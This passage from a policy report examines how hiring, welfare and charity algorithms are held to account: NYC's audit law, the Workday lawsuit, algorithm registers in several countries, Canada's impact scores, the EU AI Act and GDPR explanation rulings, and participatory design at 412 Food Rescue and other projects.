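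If an employer has too little data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. The city has set no requirements for this data. A correspondence audit, which changes only the name on an application, could supply it without asking real applicants about their race.

Business groups also object to further local rules. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that a package of new city bills would burden small businesses and add to a confusing patchwork of laws. He also objected to making businesses comply with standards that the city had not yet defined. The experience with Local Law 144 supports his complaint about undefined standards, since the department had to rewrite its draft rules after public comments, and enforcement began six months after the law took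 effect. But the city could address that complaint by setting clearer standards while keeping the audits.

### Suing the company that made the tool

Discrimination lawsuits can hold a company liable for a tool's effects, which the audit law doesn't do. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

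Workday wasn't the employer for any of those jobs, so the case depends on whether a vendor can be liable for screening on an employer's behalf. US discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was an agent if employers had given it their traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. A spreadsheet company would not be an agent in this sense, because its software doesn't take over that task.

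On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed more of the case to proceed. Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report. Lin disagreed because the alleged conduct took place at the company's California headquarters. She also called the argument "odd" because it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

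The judge also let stand a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it. The plaintiffs separately allege discrimination against Black people, women and people over 40. None of these rulings establishes that the software is biased. Workday denies the claims and says its tools consider only job qualifications, undergo rigorous testing and don't make hiring decisions.

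Software that ignores race, age and disability could still discriminate against disabled applicants, because an employment gap can result from illness. A New York audit would be unlikely to reveal this. If men and women of every ethnic group had employment gaps equally often, a tool that rejected everyone with a gap could have perfect impact ratios.

A charity that buys such a tool shouldn't expect the vendor's liability to replace its own. Under Local Law 144, the employer must make sure that the tool has been audited, even if the vendor arranged the audit, and applicants can still bring discrimination claims against the employer. A vendor's assurance that its product is "compliant" may only mean that an auditor has calculated the ratios. Before signing a contract, the charity could ask for results at the pass mark it intends to use and for permission to run its own tests, including on career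 gaps. It should also settle who will supply the evidence and pay the legal costs if a rejected applicant sues.

### State and federal rules

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (September 2026) describes a country without a broad national AI law, where states and cities are making their own rules. Illinois has regulated some uses of AI in hiring. Colorado passed a much broader act in 2024, covering important decisions in areas such as employment and housing, but postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

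Federal policy has moved away from disparate impact, the idea behind the impact ratio. Under this doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group without a sufficient business justification, even if the employer meant no harm. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the doctrine, and in December 2025 he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The April order makes federal agencies less likely to act on a poor ratio. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law, so an applicant can still sue over it if she finds out that a tool screened her application.

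## Public registers, impact assessments and the right to an explanation

New York City makes employers publish figures about their hiring software, while other governments mostly require written descriptions. An algorithm register is a public list in which an authority describes the algorithms it uses. Some governments also require impact assessments, such as those Australian agencies must complete before introducing a new recruitment tool. A right to an explanation lets people ask how a tool reached a decision about them.

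### What a register entry tells an applicant

The Dutch government launched its national algorithm register in 2022, where public bodies describe each algorithm on a standard form. The register held 675 descriptions at the start of 2025, according to a letter from the interior ministry to parliament (*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). By 5 June 2026 it held 1,450, and 513 organisations had joined, according to the register's *Dashboard* (2026).

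The Algorithm Register still lists Smart Check, the welfare tool that Amsterdam abandoned. Suppose Karin, the invented applicant whom the tool flagged partly because she had three addresses on file, looks it up.

| Karin's question | What she finds in the entry |
|---|---|
| Did the city use the tool on my application? | Yes, if she applied during the pilot |
| What information did it use? | Broad categories: address, housing, earlier benefits, assets and income |
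| How much did each item count? | Nothing |
| What score leads to an investigation? | Nothing |
| How often is the tool wrong, and about whom? | An assurance that it treats most groups more equally than staff do |
| How can I challenge a flag? | A general email address |

The entry also links to the city's privacy assessment, where a lawyer might find more. But Karin could not learn from the entry that her old addresses had raised her score, and a researcher could not test the assurance about equal treatment without the city's data.

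### What is missing from the Dutch register

The growing number of entries doesn't show how complete the register is, because there is no full list of algorithms to compare it with. The best check covers only central government. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 organisations about their AI and learned of 433 systems, 5 per cent of which were in the register. That figure somewhat overstates the gap, because 167 of the systems were experiments. DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, a summary of the audit, also notes that organisations don't have to register every system. Even without the experiments, the register covered at most about 9 per cent of the systems.

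The organisations said they had not weighed the benefits of more than half their systems against the risks. The auditors concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. That incentive weakens any disclosure rule that applies only to risky tools and lets the organisation using a tool decide how risky it is.

The register has more than doubled since then, but the cabinet conceded in August 2025 that registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025). A month later the interior ministry decided not to make registration a legal duty for the time being, and asked the government's internal auditors to check the quality and completeness of the entries. The health ministry set a modest target, writing to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that each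 of its organisations with "impactful" algorithms should publish at least one by the end of 2025 and the rest in 2026.

Councils vary even more. In June 2026 Amsterdam had 69 entries, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43. Rotterdam had 28, fewer than half the number of advanced algorithms its audit office had counted. Maastricht and Deventer had joined but published nothing, and Gouda had not joined. The privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says smaller organisations more often fall behind because they have few staff to manage new technology. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (October 2026) reports that entries are incomplete and that algorithms bought from vendors are a blind spot. This gap is serious because small councils are more likely to buy a tool than to build one.

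Registration matters even for algorithms meant to help people. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits office has used an algorithm called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them an adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, and the algorithm had found most of them. But in May 2025 the Court of Audit warned that the office could also look for fraud using what parents told their advisers, because staff who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (5 December 2026) reported that the office was still using the algorithm and had not registered it. If a register entry had disclosed this risk, parents could at least have asked who would read the notes before they accepted help.

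Auditors discovered that problem because they had a right to inspect the office. Justice ministry inspectors likewise exposed the errors in algorithms that the probation service used to predict reoffending, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). It is hard to find clear cases in which a register entry led someone to change or challenge a tool. Waag's *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid* suggests that advisers look up the algorithm that affected a client and read about its safeguards, which is sensible but only works if the algorithm has an entry. So far, outsiders seem to have used the register mainly to show what is missing from it, as Bagchi did for the ten largest municipalities.

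### Registers in Britain, Australia and the United States

The British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains that each record has a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed tier for experts. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* adds that records cover the technology behind a tool and how staff manage its risks. Departments were slow to publish records until the government came under pressure. In March 2025 parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised them for publishing only 33 by January.

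The government then promised to publish records for all relevant tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and did so by the end of the year. By April 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The promise did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, although they also have a duty to publish. Councils have no such duty, so an English council can use a language model to summarise care notes without publishing a record.

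A duty to publish doesn't guarantee useful information. Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many were hard to find or uninformative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses under a 2020 presidential order that Congress later wrote into law. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found that most of the inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses. The inventories leave out tools that states and counties run, such as Allegheny County's housing score, even if federal money pays for the programme.

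Outsiders can also build a register. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024) includes a Chilean repository run by a university. Such a project doesn't depend on officials being willing to list their tools, but its researchers can describe only what they manage to find out.

### Canada's impact score

Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment since 2020 before they automate all or part of an administrative decision. The assessment is an online questionnaire of roughly a hundred questions. Answers about risk earn points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, is the raw impact score. Answers about safeguards, such as consultation, bias testing and a way to appeal, earn separate points. If a department gets at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards, its score falls by 15 per cent:

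final score = raw score × 0.85.

Otherwise, the raw score is the final score. A final score of up to 25 per cent puts the tool at level I, up to 50 at level II, up to 75 at level III, and anything higher at level IV.

The example below uses an imaginary tool that scores applications for an emergency housing grant. The points are invented, and the maximum is 100 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Area | Answer | Points | Maximum |
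|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Applicants are poor and often in crisis | 9 | 13 |
| System | Software assesses each claim and recommends an outcome | 6 | 10 |
| Algorithm | A vendor keeps the model secret | 6 | 9 |
| Decision | It concerns access to a benefit | 4 | 5 |
| Impact | A refusal could lead to eviction, but the applicant can reapply | 18 | 31 |
| Data | Personal data from two other agencies | 15 | 32 |
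| Total | | 58 | 100 |

A score of 58 puts the tool at level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department also reports strong safeguards, the score falls to 49.3 and the tool drops to level II, where software may decide alone. The applicant faces the same risk of eviction in both cases. The discount rewards departments for taking precautions, but it can remove one of the most important, the requirement that a person make the final decision. The department also answers the questions itself.

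The Canadian system has an advantage over a simple register because the answers to its questionnaire trigger duties. Departments must also publish the completed assessment, so outsiders can dispute an answer. However, departments had published fewer than 30 assessments by 2024, while researchers led by Joanna Redden had found 303 automated tools across Canadian public bodies. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since the researchers included tools that the federal rules don't cover. The rules don't apply to charities, but a charity could use the questionnaire voluntarily.

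### Which tools the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties according to risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes software used to target job adverts, filter applications, evaluate candidates, or inform decisions on promotion and dismissal. It also includes tools that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. In education, the list covers admissions and the assessment of pupils' learning.

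A maker can claim an exemption if its tool only does a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Tools that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate them, do not qualify, so a tool that ranks applicants would rarely be exempt. A points score with rules that staff wrote themselves would probably not count as AI, even if important decisions depend on it. The Act would therefore probably not have covered Los Angeles's homelessness questionnaire.

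Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some users of high-risk tools to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. They must describe how and how often they will use the tool, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, as well as users of certain credit and insurance tools. The Act's introductory text lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services, so a charity that uses a high-risk tool in one of these areas may have to carry out an assessment.

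| Organisation and tool | High-risk? | Rights assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Council scores welfare applications | Yes | Yes |
| Charity selects residents for a shelter it runs for a council | Yes | Yes |
| The same charity ranks job applicants | Yes | Probably |
| Campaigning charity ranks job applicants | Yes | No |
| Private hardship fund rates appeals for its own money | Probably not | No |

Excluding the hardship fund leaves a large gap. A family refused rent money by a charity may be as badly off as one refused by a council, but the Act treats only the council's tool as high-risk. Public authorities must also publish a summary of the assessment in an EU database, whereas a charity only has to report the results to the regulator.

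### The dates and the 2026 changes

These duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because technical standards and national regulators were not ready, and the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) the following July. According to the National Law Review, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which include employment and education.

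The duties apply later, or not at all, to older tools. A hiring tool first sold before December 2027 is covered only if its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling the unchanged version. A charity could buy that version in 2029 without having to do a rights assessment. Makers and users of tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

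The amendment also makes the assessment easier to complete. The EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire, and organisations can refer to or reuse parts of an existing privacy assessment. However, a privacy assessment may contain little about whether a tool allocates fewer homes to one group.

Under another change, a maker that considers its tool exempt must still list it in the EU database but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. Regulators can request the full reasoning. Dutch auditors found an incentive to classify tools as low-risk, so the reasons for an exemption are among the information outsiders most need.

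The amendment does help organisations that want to test for bias by letting them use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when other data wouldn't be enough, under strict conditions on security and deletion. Previously, this permission covered only the makers of high-risk tools. It now extends to their users and to other AI systems, including the hardship fund's. Under the law, however, this permission creates no obligation to look for bias.

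### What an organisation must explain to a person

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, already restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where it allows them, the person can ask for human review and for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what counts as a decision by software. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and the bank made the decision.

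The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and the agency claimed to decide nothing. The ruling also matters to a council that buys an eligibility score, because a staff signature may not be enough to avoid the law if staff approve nearly every recommendation. The courts still have to decide how strongly staff must rely on the score for the law to apply.

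A second case settled how much an organisation must explain. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested her credit was very good. A court-appointed expert thought she needed the formula, the value given to each of her details, and a list of other people's scores for comparison.

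In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if they are complex, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula would not satisfy the law, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

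For Karin, such an explanation might be that the tool would not have flagged her if she had had only one address on file. It is unclear whether she would have had a right to this explanation, because Amsterdam's staff made the final decision and a flag led only to an investigation.

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It covers significant decisions based on most of the listed high-risk tools, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which takes effect in December 2027.

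### Trade secrets and the limits of an explanation

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected it from giving more information. The court held that a company that objects on these grounds must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret, and the court ruled that countries can't decide this in advance. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. It could have helped in a dispute like Houston's, because a judge could have examined other pupils' results without giving them to the teacher.

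The right to an explanation is slow to enforce. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had failed to explain its decision, and the European ruling came more than five years later. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long, and someone who needs emergency housing can't wait that long. The right also doesn't help people who never learn that there was a decision, such as the mothers ARMMAN's software ranked low.

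Even a prompt and truthful explanation may not reveal bias. The US hospital that selected patients by predicted cost could have truthfully told a Black patient that her score was low because she had used little care the year before. Researchers only found the bias when they compared thousands of patients.

### Whether disclosure reduces bias

Some of the best evidence that public disclosure can reduce bias comes from commercial face-analysis software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three companies' programs, which guessed a person's gender from a photograph and made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested new versions and found that the error rate for these women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of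 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group.

The companies weren't randomly assigned to the audit and might have improved their software anyway, but the gap between audited and unaudited companies suggests that the publicity helped. The researchers had published a measured error under each company's name, and the companies had customers they could lose and engineers who could fix the problem. By contrast, a typical register entry gives no error rates, and welfare applicants can't take their applications elsewhere.

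Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, explain why openness alone often achieves little. If the people who see a problem have no power to make an organisation respond, disclosure changes nothing and may leave them more cynical. It can also shift the work of oversight to individuals, who must find the documents, understand them and complain. An organisation can publish so much that the important facts are hard to find. A description of a system may also soon be out of date, as Smart Check's entry was after the pilot. Ananny and Crawford argue that accountability requires examining the whole system of people and software, including who can change it.

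Their argument fits the case of Amsterdam's Participation Council, which could object to Smart Check but not stop it. But power achieves little without documents too. South Africa's High Court needed the exact wording of the grant rules, and the hospital researchers needed to know the health score's target variable. A disclosure rule should therefore be judged by whether the documents reach someone who can act on them. The amended AI Act, for example, lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain a tool's documentation through the regulator.

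Officials also worry that publication will help people cheat. This is a reasonable objection to publishing the exact threshold of a fraud check if applicants can adjust their answers to stay below it. The objection is weaker where an office checks applicants' answers against its own records, because an applicant can't easily change her date of birth or payment history. Secrecy also doesn't stop insiders, such as the Los Angeles case managers with a reputation for giving every client the top score.

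The objection hardly applies to error rates. If a city published how often its tool wrongly flagged women, migrants or parents, nobody could use those figures to get a false claim past the tool. The figures would also be more useful to a court, an auditor or a campaign group than most of what the registers now contain.

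## Letting affected people and charities shape the tools: food donations in Pittsburgh

Participation lets affected people help decide what a tool should do, whereas registers and explanations usually reach them after somebody else has decided. One of the most thorough attempts at participation was at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each built a computer model of their own priorities, then used the models to vote on where donations should go.

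### Who took part

When a shop or canteen has surplus food, a dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue chooses a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. At the time of the project, a dispatcher could have to place more than 100 donations on a busy day and often made the most convenient choice. As a result, 20 per cent of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more evenly, but many donors were in wealthier areas, so taking food to poorer areas could mean longer drives.

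*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work on this problem. The 23 participants included all three staff members who oversaw donation matching. The others answered an email that staff sent to the charity's contacts: eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a background survey had at least a bachelor's degree.

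The researchers did not invite the people who eat the food. They said that these clients rarely know how the food reaches them, and that the charity did not have their contact details for privacy reasons. Staff from the pantries and shelters spoke for them instead.

### How each person built a model

The models used eight factors, including travel time, the recipient's size, the poverty rate in the area it serves and the number of weeks since it last received a donation. The researchers chose these based on what people connected with the charity had told them in an earlier study, *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo).

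Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one should get a donation. A computer then found the weights that best fitted those choices. Suppose a volunteer's answers produce this formula, with every factor on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 2 × poverty + 1 × weeks since last donation − 1 × travel time.

A nearby pantry with values of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.5. A more distant shelter in a poor area, with values of 0.75, 0.7 and 0.5, scores 1.7. Because people don't answer with perfect consistency, the method treats each score as uncertain and predicts only how likely a choice is:

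chance of choosing the shelter = Φ(1.7 − 0.5) = 88%,

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value.

Participants could also write their own points score, and 15 did. They then compared it with their trained model on 50 new pairs. Among the 14 people with complete results, the trained models predicted 83 per cent of answers on average and the handwritten ones 78 per cent. Ten of the 15 chose the trained model. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his own rule, although it matched 76 per cent of his answers and the trained model 90 per cent. He thought a policy should come from principles rather than a series of individual decisions.

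One staff member favoured poorer areas when she wrote her rule but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs. The way the researchers asked about priorities therefore affected the answers they recorded, as it had in the survey on Spanish-language adverts.

### How the models voted

For each donation, every model ranks all the organisations that could take it. The Borda count turns these rankings into points. With m organisations, the one ranked k-th gets m − k points. If there are three organisations, the first gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. Here is an invented example with three voters.

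| | Dispatcher | Pantry worker | Volunteer | Points with equal votes | Points with weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 1st (2) | 2nd (1) | 3rd (0) | 3 | 116 |
| Shelter in a poor area | 3rd (0) | 1st (2) | 1st (2) | 4 | 86 |
| After-school club | 2nd (1) | 3rd (0) | 2nd (1) | 2 | 65 |

With equal votes, the shelter gets the food. However, all but one participant thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. On average they gave staff 46 per cent of the vote, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The last column shows the three voters' points multiplied by 46, 24 and 19. With these weights, the food goes to the nearby pantry.

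Each group's share was divided equally among its members. Each staff member therefore had about 15 per cent of the vote, five times as much as each person from a recipient organisation. This mattered because staff gave more weight to travel time and recent donations than the other groups did.

The dispatcher saw the 12 highest-ranked organisations and made the final choice. For each one, the screen showed its points, how each group had ranked it on average, and any factor on which it was in the top tenth. A dispatcher could see, for example, that volunteers ranked a shelter much higher than staff did.

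### What the votes would have changed

The results in *WeBuildAI* come from a simulation in which the researchers ran the voting system on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed between March and August 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is perfect equality, 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
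| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median income in the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system spread the food more evenly, slightly favoured poorer areas and shortened the typical drive. Choosing at random would have spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas.

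The shorter drives are the least certain result. The simulation accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organisation took, but a real dispatcher also has to find an organisation that answers the phone and accepts the donation. Some of the longer drives in 2018 may have happened because a closer organisation had turned the donation down.

The simulation also does not show that participation caused the improvement, because the researchers did not test a rule written by staff alone. Other food charities have changed their matching without such a vote, as far as their published accounts show. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) describes how researchers used theory and experiments to choose the rule for a platform that sends rejected truckloads to food banks. Stanford University's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026) reports that a redesigned system at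 the US network Feeding America sent more food to smaller food banks and reduced waste.

There is clearer evidence that participation can build trust and uncover disagreements. Everyone said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer, although they were speaking to the researchers who had built the system. One volunteer still called the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but found that the volunteers' models varied widely.

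### What stayed in use

Lee and colleagues planned to test the system in daily work, but no results from that test seem to have appeared. Procaccia, one of the project's researchers, still presented the results on past donations in a spring 2026 lecture (*Social Choice and AI*).

The charity now uses a simpler tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which became available in 2024. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* explains that the tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or haven't had a donation recently. Food Rescue Hero, the nonprofit that runs the software, says it identified the important factors with Lee and another researcher, but its account doesn't mention voting models.

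The tool also leaves out local need, although every participant in the original project favoured poorer areas. Food Rescue Hero says data on food insecurity are missing for some of the places where it works. The 2019 models used census poverty rates instead, which might make up for some of the missing data.

Ridge, one of Food Rescue Hero's directors, writes in *People Over Algorithms* that the quarter of sites that had received the fewest donations received twice as many after the tool's launch. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the tool helped. Some sites are in the bottom quarter only because they had an unlucky few months, and they would probably have received more later anyway. A comparison with similar charities that did not yet have the tool would help to separate its effect from this expected recovery.

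A vote that sends more food to a distant pantry achieves little if no driver collects it. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025), a study with 412 Food Rescue, cites an earlier finding about software that decides which volunteers to alert. Volunteers completed almost 90 per cent of trips in some areas, such as downtown, but only 40 per cent in some outer suburbs.

### What officials in Los Angeles wanted

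In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who influence how Los Angeles allocates homes. The researchers showed them a model that two of the team had helped to develop. The model would place each homeless person in a queue for permanent supportive housing, a temporary rent subsidy or services only, to get as many people as possible out of homelessness. On past data, it helped about 300 more people than the existing method.

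By the end, 12 of the 13 saw some possible benefit, but they wanted people to keep making the decisions. They also distrusted the data, which they called "horrible", "messy" and "really crappy". Several asked for something more modest than the model, such as a tool to tell caseworkers which homes a client qualifies for or to warn them about missing forms, but the study built neither.

Officials disagreed about what would be fair. One version of the model gave each racial group permanent supportive housing at the same rate, while another equalised the rates at which the groups left homelessness. One official preferred the first because past discrimination could distort predictions of who would do well. Another objected that not everyone needs this kind of housing. Earlier research suggests that a system is very unlikely to achieve both kinds of equality.

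They were also divided over telling clients their place in the queue. Some feared that clients would lose trust if an estimate proved wrong, or would stop engaging if they learned that the wait was ten years. Another had doubts but admitted that if she were homeless, she would want to know. Only two people in the group (15 per cent) had ever been homeless.

### What immigrant charities designed

Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed (2026), in *AMINA*, worked with nonprofit groups led by Iranian immigrants, many of which send aid to Iran. They interviewed 27 people from 17 groups, held a two-hour design session with nine participants and showed a prototype to seven.

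Many of the groups were not registered, often because any connection with Iran made the process slower and more expensive, so they couldn't use discounts and fundraising services reserved for registered charities. False rumours that they supported the Iranian government also damaged their reputation. Participants wanted help with accounts and reports, a way for informal groups to prove themselves, and support for Farsi and for people who struggle with technology.

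The prototype, AMINA, offers a chat assistant, report templates, voice and translation features, and a "community verified" label for groups that others vouch for. It also has a panel where a group can answer rumours with evidence. Five of the seven people who tried AMINA wanted this panel to be prominent, but the other two worried that it would make donors suspicious. One participant warned that scammers might exploit the "community verified" label.

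AMINA is a clickable mock-up, and the researchers wrote its answers in advance. The sessions tested whether people liked the ideas, so they provide no evidence that an AI system could check facts or write accurate reports.

### Who is invited, and who pays for their time

All three projects left out most of the people with the most to lose. Lee and colleagues had practical reasons for relying on pantry staff, who know their clients, but those staff could misjudge clients just as easily as 412 Food Rescue's staff had misjudged their own volunteers. Boulder Food Rescue, a charity in Colorado, has involved such people directly. Its *BFR Participation Framework* (2019) describes clients who give feedback, volunteer and help to make decisions. The charity's research also included people who struggled to get food but received none from it.

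Participation takes time that poorer people may not have. The Pittsburgh participants earned $10 an hour, or roughly $50 for four or five sessions, and eight of the 23 dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed. Their models stayed in the vote, based on early answers they never had the chance to revise. The Los Angeles officials each received a $100 gift card for an interview of about an hour, if their employers allowed it, while participants in the AMINA study received nothing.

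A charity can reasonably leave a short survey unpaid, since payment takes money from its services and many people are happy to volunteer. Over a year of meetings, however, a manager can attend as part of her paid job, while a client may lose wages or need childcare. Unpaid participation will then tend to favour the manager's view.

### Advice without a veto

Most projects ask people for their views but leave the decisions to the designers. Amsterdam's participation council, for example, could object to the city's welfare model but not stop it. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 projects and found only three that involved the community from beginning to end. In Pittsburgh, participants' votes determined the ranking, but a dispatcher could ignore it and the charity could abandon the system.

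There are good arguments against giving every group a veto. With a veto, donors could have blocked any change, and a fifth of the organisations would have gone on receiving 70 per cent of the food. Almost all the Pittsburgh participants also wanted a dispatcher to make the final choice, because she might know things the data don't include. To give participants some power without letting one group prevent all change, a charity could agree with them, before design begins, on what test results would end the project, and promise a written answer to any objection.

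Voting also can't settle disputes about which options should be available. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) uses San Francisco's school assignment system to argue that satisfying individual preferences can hold back social justice when resources are limited. In Pittsburgh, participants could weigh travel time against poverty, but they couldn't use the vote to propose paying drivers to reach the suburbs. Lee and colleagues accept that open public discussion may be necessary where opinions are polarised.

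They consider cheating unlikely, because nobody can predict how a model will affect a particular donation. This is convincing for a single donation. Over a year, though, an employee of a small pantry could gain by always favouring small organisations, but not by much, because she has only about 3 per cent of the vote.

### What charities can do themselves

Few charities can spend a year designing a tool, and many already use one that somebody else built. Das and Flores Vryn (2025), in *AI Equity Project 2025*, report that three-quarters of 850 nonprofits used AI and half feared that it could harm marginalised communities. Only 15 per cent had any safeguards, which means at most one in five AI users had them. Awareness of bias had grown over the year, but practices to promote equity had fallen by 10 per cent.

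The cheapest safeguard is to question the vendor before signing a contract. A charity could ask what the tool predicts, whose data it was trained on, how often it is wrong about each group, and whether the charity may test it and publish the results. Community groups have had *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* since 2019, and Australian agencies receive official advice on questioning vendors. It is unclear whether these questions change what organisations buy.

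Much stronger evidence supports testing a tool on the charity's own cases. Amsterdam's pilot revealed faults that earlier tests had missed. A hardship fund could begin with 30 old appeals that experienced staff agree it should pay. If the tool wrongly rejects one such appeal in ten, it has only about a 4 per cent chance of getting all 30 right (0.9 to the power of 30). Thirty cases are too few to compare ethnic groups, so the fund should also change the names on the same appeals and run each version several times.

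Organisations have also tried appeals, with mixed results. Australia's promotion committees could consider new evidence and corrected some decisions, whereas South Africa's grant tribunal could not consider new evidence and reportedly refused almost every appeal. A small charity could ask a trustee or a partner charity to decide appeals without seeing the tool's score. It should also check some rejected cases that nobody appealed, because many people will not know they can appeal.

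All this takes money, and Das and Flores Vryn found that most nonprofits lacked the training and resources to use AI equitably. A funder that pays for a tool could also pay for testing it and compensate clients who help. Several small charities that use the same product could share a tester, as long as each still received results for its own cases. Nobody seems to have evaluated either arrangement, but New York's experience with its hiring law suggests that overseers find few problems without extra staff or expertise.

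Free tools from AI companies need particular care. They can save a small charity a lot of work, but the company can change the model, the price or the terms, and a test of the old version may not apply to the new one. One group in the AMINA study lost access to its PayPal account after donors mentioned Iran in their comments. In-house tools carry risks too. Another group depended on a system that a volunteer had written, and it often broke down when he was too busy to maintain it. Either way, a charity should keep its own copy of its records and make sure staff can still do the work by hand.
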